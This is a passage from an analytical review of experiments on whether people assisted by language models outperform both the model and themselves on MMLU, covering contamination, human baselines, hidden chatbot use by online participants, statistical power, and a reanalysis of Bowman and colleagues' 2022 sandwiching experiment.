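Rewording and reordering together lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, though neither should affect anyone who understands the question. The last step lowered it by another 4.5 points, but that step makes questions harder for everyone, because a candidate must now rule out every option instead of picking the most plausible. The remaining 8.2 points are the gap between GPT-4o's scores on MMLU and on the new questions before any rewriting. Zhao and colleagues chose harder questions, so much of this gap must reflect difficulty. Some may reflect memory of MMLU, but the figures don't show how much.

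The ranking also changed slightly. Llama 3.3 70B scored one point higher than Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU but 2.8 points lower on MMLU-CF. This could be because Llama's training data contained more of MMLU than Qwen's did, or because Llama does worse when "None of the other choices" is an option.

Together, these studies make it very likely that leading models have seen many of MMLU's questions, but they do not establish how many points this adds to the models' scores. For GPT-4o, a few points seems more plausible than 14.

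### What memorised answers do to an assisted score

Suppose a model scores 90% on MMLU but would score 80% on new questions of the same difficulty, and people without help score 60% on either. If they copy all the model's answers, they gain 30 points on MMLU but would gain only 20 on the new questions. The experiment measures the 30-point gain correctly, but that gain overstates how much the model would help the same people at work, where the answers haven't been published in advance.

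Contamination also makes complementarity harder to show. In this example the model makes 10 mistakes per 100 MMLU questions and would make 20 per 100 new ones, so memorisation has removed half of the participants' chances to correct it. A study that uses MMLU can so overstate how much a model helps people, and also understate what people can add to the model.

Researchers could avoid both problems by using questions that were not in the model's training data, but MMLU-CF only partly provides them. Outsiders cannot give its secret half to participants, and the public half could have entered training data since its release. An easier precaution is to reword the questions, test the model alone on both versions, and keep only the questions it answers the same way both times. This would remove questions on which the model's answer depends on the exact wording, but not those it learned in several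 forms during training.

### Where the two human figures come from

The 34.5% figure is the average score of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "unspecialized humans" from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It is less than ten points above guessing. The paper does not report the number of workers, their pay, their time limit, or whether they could search the web.

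*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, asks developers who publish a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Those who have no human baseline should explain why. Of these details, the account of the 34.5% score gives only where the workers came from and a loose indication that they were not specialists.

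The 89.8% figure for experts averages the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile in the original exams with guesses for the subjects that had no such result. No group of experts took MMLU to produce it. On the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source for the subject "professional medicine", the 95th percentile was about 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues do not list which subjects' figures come from exam results.

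The figure is therefore an estimate of what a large panel would score with a top candidate for every subject. A candidate at the 95th percentile has done better than 95 in 100 people who studied for the same exam, so a typical doctor or lawyer would probably score lower. No individual could come near that score in all 57 subjects. A model that scores 90% matches this imaginary panel on exam questions, but this does not show that it is better than specialists in their own fields, because MMLU has no measured score for specialists.

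Most groups of participants will score between the two figures, which are 55 points apart. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, unaided participants scored 57.2%, nearly 23 points above the Mechanical Turk workers.

### Conditions that move an unaided score

The unaided score depends a good deal on whom researchers test and how they combine the answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human baselines for SuperGLUE, one of MMLU's predecessors, and found large differences between its tasks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned an average of $3.60 an hour for one task. The rate for others was $23.75, and only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round could continue. Researchers then had five workers answer each of 100 questions per task and counted the majority's answer as the human answer.

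A group's majority vote can score much higher than its individual members. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Because that score measures the group, an experiment in which individuals consult a model needs the individual score, here 70%, as its baseline.

Pay and time affect how hard people try. A worker who earns a fixed sum per question makes more per hour by guessing at a long legal scenario than by reading it. A bonus for correct answers gives workers a reason to read the question, but also a reason to look up the answer when that isn't allowed.

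The mix of MMLU subjects can affect a score as much as the choice of people. Suppose a group scores 70% on high-school questions and 35% on professional ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 52.5%. If four in five are high-school questions, it scores 63%. An unaided score from one sample of MMLU is therefore a poor baseline for an assisted score from another, even if the same people took both. The two conditions need either the same questions or questions assigned at random from one set.

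Web access makes it harder to separate unaided answers from assisted ones. In the audit by Reddy M and Karmakar, the correct answer's text appeared in the top five search results for 25.3% of the questions. Some of these matches must be accidental, since many answers are a single number or a common word. But the 13.8% that also shared much of the question's wording suggest that a participant could sometimes find the quiz itself. The score of a group with a search engine therefore partly measures how well people find answer keys. That group may still be the more realistic comparison for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, because few people at work have neither a search engine nor a chatbot.

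### Unaided participants who use chatbots

Since late 2022, online participants in the unaided condition have been able to open a chatbot in another window. Estimates of how many do so vary widely, partly because most researchers have to infer chatbot use from indirect signs. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one study copied or pasted text. That figure is an upper bound on chatbot use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

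Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to people on two recruitment websites in the summer of 2025. 50 were on Prolific, which specialises in research participants, and 49 were on Mechanical Turk. They judged from keystrokes, pasted text and the style of the answers that 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group had used a language model for at least one written answer. They could not confirm individual cases, and the groups were small, but no plausible error rate would explain such a large gap. The 34.5% from 2020 is unaffected because it predates ChatGPT, but repeating the measurement on Mechanical Turk today might mostly test chatbots instead of unaided people.

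The best evidence on AI use on Prolific comes from direct observation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) persuaded 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and Prolific records, and matched the two by time. Of these, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. The share of submissions involving ChatGPT did not increase over more than three years.

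That 1% is an average over all kinds of study, most of which give participants little reason to cheat, whereas an MMLU experiment gives them more. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers rather than free text. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies. Sehgal and colleagues do not report the share for knowledge tests, which could be well above 1%. They also saw only ChatGPT histories, although three-quarters of the people who shared them used another AI service more than once a month.

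The error in the measured gain depends heavily on how many unaided participants cheat. Suppose honest participants score 55% unaided, participants with the study's model score 80%, and anyone who secretly uses a chatbot scores 90%. The true gain from the model is 25 points. If 1% of the unaided group cheat on every question, the measured gain is 24.7 points. If 8% do, it is 22.2 points. At 84%, the rate that Xu and Malkin inferred for Mechanical Turk, the "unaided" group would outscore the assisted one by more than four points. The real effect of a given rate should be smaller, because people rarely cheat on every question. Of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 40% involved only one exchange with ChatGPT.

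The usual safeguards do little to prevent this. Many researchers admit only workers whose past submissions were nearly all approved, but everyone in the survey by Xu and Malkin had an approval rate above 98%. Sehgal and colleagues found that such a filter fails because researchers approve assisted submissions about as often as the rest, at a rate of 99.6%. Researchers even approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies that expressly forbade AI. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers.

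Asking people not to use AI may help a little. When Xu and Malkin added this request on Prolific, they found no suspected cases of AI use among 50 people, compared with four in the group without the request, but chance could easily produce that difference. Their most reliable signs of chatbot use were copying and pasting, which would miss a participant who asks a chatbot on a phone and then clicks an answer. For a multiple-choice test, the dependable solution is to have unaided participants answer in a room where someone can see their screens and phones, though this costs more per person and usually means fewer participants.

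## Chance, ceiling and the room left for human help

Even when nobody cheats, MMLU limits what an assisted score can show, because people get some answers right by guessing and flawed questions keep even a perfectly informed person below 100%. Between these limits, an experiment can detect human help only on questions that the model gets wrong.

### How much of a score is guesswork

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. The expected score S is

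S = K + (1 − K)/4, so K = (4S − 1)/3

Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants scored 57.2%, which gives K = 43%. The Mechanical Turk workers scored 34.5%, which gives K of about 13%. Guessing also makes differences in knowledge look smaller. Someone who learns the answers to 20 more questions in 100 gains only 15 points, because they would have guessed five of them correctly anyway.

K is only a rough summary, because most people are not simply certain or clueless. If the same participants could always rule out two wrong options, their guesses would be right half the time, and their 57.2% would imply K = 14%. By contrast, people who confidently pick a wrong option because of a misconception do worse than chance, so the formula underestimates what they know.

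### The highest score an honest answerer can expect

The audit by Gema and colleagues put the share of flawed questions at 6.49%. If q is the chance that a perfectly informed person matches the key on a flawed question, then

ceiling = 1 − 0.0649 × (1 − q)

With q = 0.25, no better than guessing, the ceiling is 95.1%. With q = 0.5 it is 96.8%.

The true q depends on the kind of flaw. It is zero when the key is wrong and about 0.5 when two options are correct. An informed person may still be able to work out the answer to an unclear question. For example, if q is 0.25 when no option is correct and 0.5 when the question or its options are unclear, the estimated shares of each flaw give a ceiling of 95.9%.

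The models' virology scores in the 2024 audit allow a rough check on q, the share of flawed questions on which a model's answer matches the key. The scores imply that the models matched the key on between 13 and 20 of the 57 flawed virology questions, so q is between 0.23 and 0.35 in that subject. Wrong keys are unusually common in virology, so q is probably higher for the test as a whole.

A model that has memorised errors in the answer key can exceed this ceiling, but a participant who answers honestly cannot expect to. If a model scores 93%, people working with it can improve on its score by only about two to four points.

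### Questions that only the person gets right

Suppose a person alone answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and a model alone answers 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the questions divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 36 | 4 |

A perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer when either the person or the model has it, would score 96. That is the model's 90 plus the six questions that only the person gets right. With the same two separate scores, that six could be anything from zero to ten. If it were zero, choosing between the two answers could not improve on the model's score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that only people were right on 8.9% of the questions in a mixture of other tests. People could still beat a perfect chooser by working out some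 of the answers that both the person and the model had got wrong.

Real participants also make mistakes when they choose. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort every case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The assisted score beats the model's score only if the cases where the AI was wrong but the final answer was right outnumber those where the AI was right but the final answer was wrong.

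They applied this test to seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. In three of the seven, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the doctors' first ones and the AI's. With spinal X-rays, doctors made 55 corrections and spoiled 25 answers, which brought their final accuracy to 88%, compared with 79% for their first diagnoses and 78% for the AI. With knee scans, radiologists made 203 corrections but spoiled 249 answers, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

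Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it, but their own counts suggest that people too often ignored good advice. Radiologists reading knee scans kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They lost far more points by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, and the other three failures follow the same pattern.

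### Answering what you know and copying the rest

A participant can beat the model without checking any of its reasoning. They answer the questions they know and copy the model on the others. If m is the model-alone score, this deferral rule gives

assisted score = K + (1 − K)m

If K = 0.43, the rule gives 83% with a model that scores 70%, a complementarity gain of 13 points. With a model that scores 93%, it gives 96%, a gain of three points. That 96% is within the range of possible ceilings, 95.1% to 96.8%. A participant who carefully examined everything the model wrote could hardly score higher than one who followed the rule, so researchers could not tell the two apart by their MMLU scores.

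Augmentation is even easier to achieve. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies found augmentation mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised.

The 96% is too optimistic because it assumes that people recognise exactly what they know. Suppose a participant feels sure about half of the questions and is right on 90% of those. Copying the 93% model on the other half brings the total to 91.5%, which is less than the 93% they would get by copying every answer. The rule helps only if the person's confident answers are right more often than the model's answers to the same questions. Moderately reliable knowledge is enough when the model is weak, but when it is strong, even slight overconfidence turns the gain into a loss.

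The formula also assumes that the person's knowledge and the model's are independent. In other words, the person knows 43% of the answers that the model gets wrong, just as they know 43% of all the others. This becomes less plausible as models improve. Suppose 80 questions in 100 are easy and 20 are obscure:

| | Person knows | Model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy questions | 52% | 99% |
| 20 obscure questions | 7% | 69% |
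| All 100 | 43% | 93% |

The overall figures are the same as before, but about six of the model's seven mistakes are now on obscure questions, where the person rarely knows the answer. The deferral rule gives just under 94% instead of 96%. Wrong answer keys reduce the gain further. A weak model also makes mistakes on easy questions, and ordinary participants can correct those mistakes. As models stop making them, a larger share of the remaining errors is on obscure or flawed questions.

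### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong keys, can describe this link between the person's mistakes and the model's. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, uses only the ability θ and the difficulty b. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(θ − b)

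where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Take a person with ability 0 and a model with ability 3. On a question of difficulty 3, the model has a 50% chance and the person, leaving guesses aside, has 5%. If people and models found the same questions difficult, a strong model would make most of its mistakes where people had little chance of correcting them.

People can therefore complement models most easily when different questions are hard for each. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2019 study which found that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines did not fully match. It also reviews a 2024 study that modelled the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems together, estimating several skills for each instead of a single ability. A medical student and a model could then have the same overall score but be strong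 on different questions.

The theory also helps researchers compare gains at different score levels. Under the Rasch model, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 93% to only 97%, a gain about five times smaller.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to estimate each of 667 participants' ability when working alone and when working with an AI. After adjusting for question difficulty and differences between people, they estimated that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. These are gains over people working alone (augmentation), not gains over both people alone and the AI alone (complementarity).

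According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the two abilities are statistically distinct. That alone does not rule out the deferral rule, since two people with the same knowledge may differ in how readily they copy the AI. How well people worked with the AI on questions it could solve had a correlation of 0.80 with how well they worked with it on questions it could not. This is better evidence that participants did more than copy, because copying would help only on questions the AI could solve.

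How readily people copy an AI's answers depends partly on how capable they think it is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked people to estimate scores on sets of 12 four-option trivia questions. Participants who received no feedback expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic. Someone with these expectations may copy the AI even on a topic they know better than it does.

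### Combining answers by confidence

Researchers can also combine a person's answer with a model's by formula, without any conversation between the two. The obvious method is to give more weight to whichever is more confident. For questions with two options, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, add up the evidence for the first option:

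evidence = β₀ + β₁ × (person's signed confidence) + β₂ × (model's signed confidence)

A confidence is positive if the person or model chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. The researchers estimate the weights β from earlier answers, so a person or model whose confidence has been a good guide gets more weight. The combined answer is the first option if the weighted total is above zero.

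Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one abstract was real and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. Adding the judgements of human experts improved every combination of three Llama 2 models, although each model alone was slightly better than the experts. When the formula left out confidence, adding people no longer helped reliably. The researchers avoided the strongest models because people can add little to a model that is far better than they are.

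The method works best when the partners make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested people and machines on recognising noisy images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the judgements of a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines. A person was therefore often a more useful partner for a machine than another machine was, provided that the person and the machine did not differ too much in accuracy.

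Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn two partners' well-calibrated confidences into a choice between two options. They proved that any such rule will do worse than the less accurate partner for some pairs, unless it almost always follows the same partner. This is compatible with the success of Yáñez and colleagues because they fitted their weights to answers from the same task, whereas the theorem concerns a rule that has to work for every possible pair. On MMLU, researchers would likewise need to estimate the weights from people and models answering similar questions.

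Good calibration is not enough either. A model that is 93% sure of every answer and right on 93% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 7% that are wrong. In a milder case, Xu and colleagues' model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so choosing by confidence scored only 0.4 points higher than the model alone.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that no confidence-based rule can beat the better partner once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold. When both partners are equally accurate and little better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. That approximation is no use for strong models on MMLU. If a person scores 57% and a model 93%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed about 0.32. At that value, although the correlation looks low, the person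 misses every question the model misses and so cannot correct any of its errors.

All these results concern people and models whose answers are already fixed. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude teams that reach new answers through conversation.

### When advice makes a person worse

A person who sees a model's answer must decide how much it should change their mind. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a common error in that decision called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence.

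In their medical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent alarms mean 83%. But if both alarms come from the same shadow on the same X-ray and the second adds no information, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts the shadow twice will wrongly believe it is 83%.

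In this framework, the benefit of assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the cost of using it badly. Assistance augments the person when the value is larger and impairs them when the cost is larger. To find where one gives way to the other, Amin and colleagues consider a person who estimates an unknown number and loses the square of the error. The person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If p, h and a measure the strength of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, the expected losses are

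person alone: 1/(p + h)

AI alone: 1/(p + a)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The last term is the penalty for overlap. With p = h = 1 and λ = 0.67, three strengths of AI give three different results:

| Strength of the AI's evidence (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | Person with AI |
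| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse, while the middling one produces complementarity, meaning the pair does better than either alone. The strong AI still helps the person, but it does better alone than the pair does. This last result matches the average pattern the AutoAnalysis meta-analysis found in real experiments.

When the overlap is below one half, any AI, however weak, helps the person. In this example, complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap exceeds 0.75, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. At any overlap above zero, an AI that improves enough works best alone, because the person keeps giving too much weight to evidence that the AI has already used. Amin and colleagues therefore call automation inevitable, but only if people never learn to use the AI better.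 A person who weighed the evidence correctly would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone.

The exact thresholds do not apply to MMLU, where a small shift in belief matters only if it changes the chosen option. But the same error can still occur. A participant may half-remember a false claim from a popular website and ask a model trained on the same site. The model repeats the claim, and the participant takes this as confirmation and stops checking.

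### How many answers an experiment needs

Gains of a few points are easy to confuse with luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Researchers can adapt it to people by counting independent answers in each of two separate conditions with true scores p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

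The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True scores | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | about 150 |
| 93% and 96% | about 900 |
| 93% and 94% | about 9,500 |

A small experiment can therefore show that a good model helps people who know little, but researchers need more than 60 times as many answers to show that people add one point to a strong model's score.

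Even these figures are too low if each person answers several questions. One person's answers are correlated, since a well-informed participant tends to do well throughout, and so are different people's answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for planning such comparisons, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. In tests of models where several questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping could triple the margin of error.

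Suppose each participant answers 20 questions and the correlation between any two of their answers is 0.1. The number of answers needed per condition then rises from 900 to about 2,600, which requires 130 people. If they all answer the same 50 questions, recruiting more people won't show whether the result holds for other questions, because the model may happen to be unusually helpful on those 50.

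Researchers can recover some precision by comparing each assisted answer with the model's own answer to the same question. Most pairs will match, so the result depends only on the wrong answers that participants correct and the right answers they spoil. If participants correct four answers in 100 and spoil one, about 430 pairs are enough to detect the three-point gain, before allowing for grouped answers.

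## The 2022 experiment with assisted people and its reanalysis

In the first experiment to give people a model's help with MMLU, four people worked through the same 100 questions and gave about 400 assisted answers. The model was weak by today's standards. Bowman and colleagues published the results on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their unaided participants are unlikely to have used a chatbot.

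### How the experiment worked

Surge AI, a company that finds people to label data for AI developers, recruited and paid the participants. Five people worked on MMLU and five others on a second test. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Bowman and colleagues still thought they all made a serious effort, partly because each sent several pages of questions and comments.

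Each MMLU participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers drew both sets at random from the validation questions. They avoided the test questions because they expected to read many of the questions they used, and researchers in this field are not supposed to read test questions. In pilot runs, they found recurring formatting errors in MMLU. Its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, and the experiment used the corrected version.

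The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The chat window's reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the participant's screen. According to the instructions, the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one mistake could affect everything it wrote afterward. After a reset, a participant could ask again and check whether the answer changed. Participants then chose an option and one of five confidence levels: 25% (a blind guess), 42%, 60%, 80% or certainty.

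As soon as a participant submitted an answer, the software revealed the correct one. The researchers wanted this feedback to help participants find out which ways of questioning the model worked, and to encourage them to try more. They expected it to teach people little about the subjects, because the questions were so varied. There is little sign that participants learned anything, since only two of the four MMLU participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first.

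All participants answered 100 questions with the model before working alone. Anything they learned would have raised their unaided scores and made the model look less helpful, while fatigue or boredom could have lowered those scores and made it look more helpful.

### The scores

The results for MMLU were:

| Condition | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 57.2% | 6 |
| People unaided, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 |
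| Model, no examples | 57.2% | 6 |
| Model, five examples | 61.9% | 4 |
| Model, best of 20 written attempts | 65.6% | 16 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 12 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 |

The augmentation gain was 18.2 points. The complementarity gain, measured against the model's best score, was 9.8 points. Each of the four participants scored above 71% with the model, so the gain did not depend on one person. Even their combined vote was well below the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts.

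One weakness is that the assisted and unaided scores each come from a separate sample of 100 questions, while the model answered the whole validation set. If the assisted sample happened to be easy, the assisted score would be too high. If the four participants' mistakes were unrelated, the margin of error on the assisted score of 75.4% would be about four points either way. If they all got the same questions right and wrong, it would be about eight. Even then, the gain of 9.8 points is slightly larger than the 8.8-point margin of error on the difference. The four participants therefore probably did outperform the model, but the gain could be anywhere from one point to nearly 19.

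Sandwiching is meant to test what happens when the model is ahead of the participants, but on MMLU the model had little or no lead. Without examples, it scored the same as they did, and its best score was slightly below the score of their unaided vote.

The second test, QuALITY, has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each question, while the model had the full text. People scored 48.6% unaided and the model scored 66.9% at best, but people with the model scored 76.8%, or 86.0% when their answers were combined by weighted vote. The model outscored unaided people mainly because of the time limit.

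### A question about a deed

Conversations about MMLU questions averaged two resets and 10.9 turns, apparently counting both sides. Bowman and colleagues published two randomly chosen MMLU conversations. One concerns a widower who sells farmland to a development company. The deed requires anyone who later divides the land to make each lot at least two acres and limit it to single-family homes. The question is whether this restriction is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

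The participant began by describing the case without the four options. The model called the restriction a "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the options. The participant asked for other names for it, but none of those was an option either. The participant then reset the conversation and asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment. The model explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something and an affirmative covenant is a promise to do something. The participant asked which of these a limit on lot size would be, and the model answered that it would be a negative covenant. The participant also asked what an easement was, reset the conversation again and pasted in the whole question with its options. The model again answered that it was a negative covenant, and the participant chose that option, which was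 correct.

By the end, this person could probably have defended the answer without the model, because anyone who has read the two definitions can see that a rule against small lots forbids something. But the model gave the right answer as soon as it saw the options, so a participant could have earned the same point with one message instead of eight by pasting in the question and options and copying the reply. The other random conversation, about the sociologist Max Weber, also ended with the participant choosing the model's answer, and neither conversation shows a person correcting the model.

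Participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before asking about the question itself, and one wrote that this helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to look for inconsistencies. The model readily accepted corrections, which helped when participants had spotted a real mistake, but it sometimes accepted their misunderstandings too.

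### More confident than accurate

With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On average, people went from slightly underestimating themselves to overestimating themselves by about five points. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the five confidence levels, doubled from 6 to 12. A level with only a few answers counts as much as one with hundreds, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

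The weighted vote was even worse calibrated. It multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest product. The vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Much of this overconfidence comes from the multiplication. Suppose all four participants are 80% sure of the same option and divide the remaining 20% equally among the other three. Each then favours that option over any other by 12 to 1, so multiplying their probabilities gives odds of more than 20,000 to 1. Those odds would make sense if the four had reached their views independently, but they had all consulted the same model. Multiplying therefore counts one piece of evidence several times, which is correlation neglect again.

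The paper includes an example of a participant whom the model misled. The question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Kurt Lewin, Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White. The participant first asked about the experiment in general. Then, with resets in between, they asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and whether authoritarian leadership had. The model replied that neither had, and the participant chose democratic leadership. In standard accounts of the experiment, the authoritarian groups did the most work.

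This participant had used true-or-false questions and resets, as others recommended. The technique failed because the model made the same mistake in each conversation. The only clue was that the model named democratic leadership as the most productive in the second conversation, but ranked "participative" leadership above both authoritarian and democratic in the third. Someone who did not know the experiment could easily have taken "participative" and "democratic" to mean the same thing.

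### The excluded participant and other limitations

Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each test but excluded one from each group who had done far better unaided than the rest. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%. The researchers could not rule out cheating but thought this person was unusually good at trivia. They excluded the person because the experiment required participants who lacked knowledge that the model had, and this participant scored well above the model.

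The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to observe cases in which the model doesn't help at all. With the fifth person included, the average unaided score would have been 62.6%. If that person had scored 84% with the model as well, the average augmentation gain would have fallen from 18.2 points to 14.6. Complementarity is less sensitive to the exclusion, because the fifth person would have had to score about 26% with the model, hardly better than guessing, to bring the group's assisted average down to the model's best score. The exclusion therefore doesn't explain why assisted people beat the model, but it leaves open whether the model would have helped people who already knew a lot.

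The decision to reveal the answers matters more for oversight. People who supervise a model on questions that nobody can yet answer get no such feedback, so they have to judge for themselves when their way of questioning it is reliable enough to use. The 2022 participants did not have to make that judgement. The researchers planned to let participants in later experiments practise on a different task instead.

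The experiment also used only questions with one clear answer and a model that participants couldn't retrain. The result may understate what a model can contribute, because participants saw only the model's answers to their questions. Researchers might have been able to extract more knowledge from the model by giving it different incentives or examining its internal workings.

Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had some training in the task participants needed help with. Oversight will matter most on tasks that are less like a model's training, where its help may be worse. The researchers did not consider the method accurate enough for important decisions. People using the model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, sometimes while very confident.

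### Fewer messages, better answers

In 2022 the participants' own accounts suggested that careful questioning had produced the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this idea on the original data, which Bowman and colleagues gave them together with the data from a replication. They counted how many messages participants had sent before right and wrong answers:

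| Average messages per question | Before right answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original experiment | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original experiment | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, participants who sent more messages answered correctly less often. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original experiment and 15% lower odds in the replication. If a participant would otherwise have a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, five extra messages correspond to a chance of about 68% by the first estimate and 57% by the second. Participants were also less often correct if they sent more than one message, or if they reset the conversation at least once. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference.

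The statistical tests treat about 400 answers as independent, but in the original experiment the answers all came from four people, who answered the same questions. Some of the original results are barely significant and could lose significance under a stricter analysis. The main difference in the replication is more convincing because it is large.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants were partly following the deferral rule, answering what they knew and copying the model on the rest.

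It matters whether the gain came from questioning or deferral because improvements in models would affect the two differently. Deferral helps only while people know things the model does not. If participants were skilled at finding weaknesses in the model's answers, some of that skill might still be useful with a model that knew everything they did.

The QuALITY results offer some support for deferral as the explanation on MMLU. Participants had almost certainly not read the stories before, so they could not already know the answers, and deferral would have been little use. This fits the lack of any link between messages and accuracy on QuALITY. But the five-minute limit could equally explain the lack of a link, because it kept people from having long conversations about hard questions.

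Combining unaided participants' MMLU answers by weighted vote removed about a fifth of their errors. For assisted participants, the vote removed only about a tenth, which suggests that they often made the same mistakes. They may have copied the same wrong answers from the same model, but flawed questions or questions that were too hard for everyone would have a similar effect. On QuALITY, where people had to check the model's claims against a text, the vote removed about two-fifths of assisted participants' errors.

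The message counts alone are weak evidence, because hard questions lead to long conversations. Suppose participants answer easy questions after one message and get 90% right. On hard questions they would get 50% right after one message, but they send eight and get 65% right. The seven extra messages raise their accuracy by 15 percentage points, yet the long conversations still end in wrong answers more often than the short ones. The same would be true if the extra messages had not helped at all.

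Since all four participants answered the same questions, researchers could compare the people who sent many messages about a question with those who sent few. This would control for the difficulty of the questions but not for how much each person already knew, and the participant who knows a subject least may send the most messages. A more reliable test would limit randomly chosen participants to a single message.

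### What the deferral rule predicts

The deferral rule also predicts a score, which can be compared with the result. The participants' unaided score implied that they knew about 43% of the answers (K = 0.43), and the model scored 57.2% without examples, so

predicted assisted score = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

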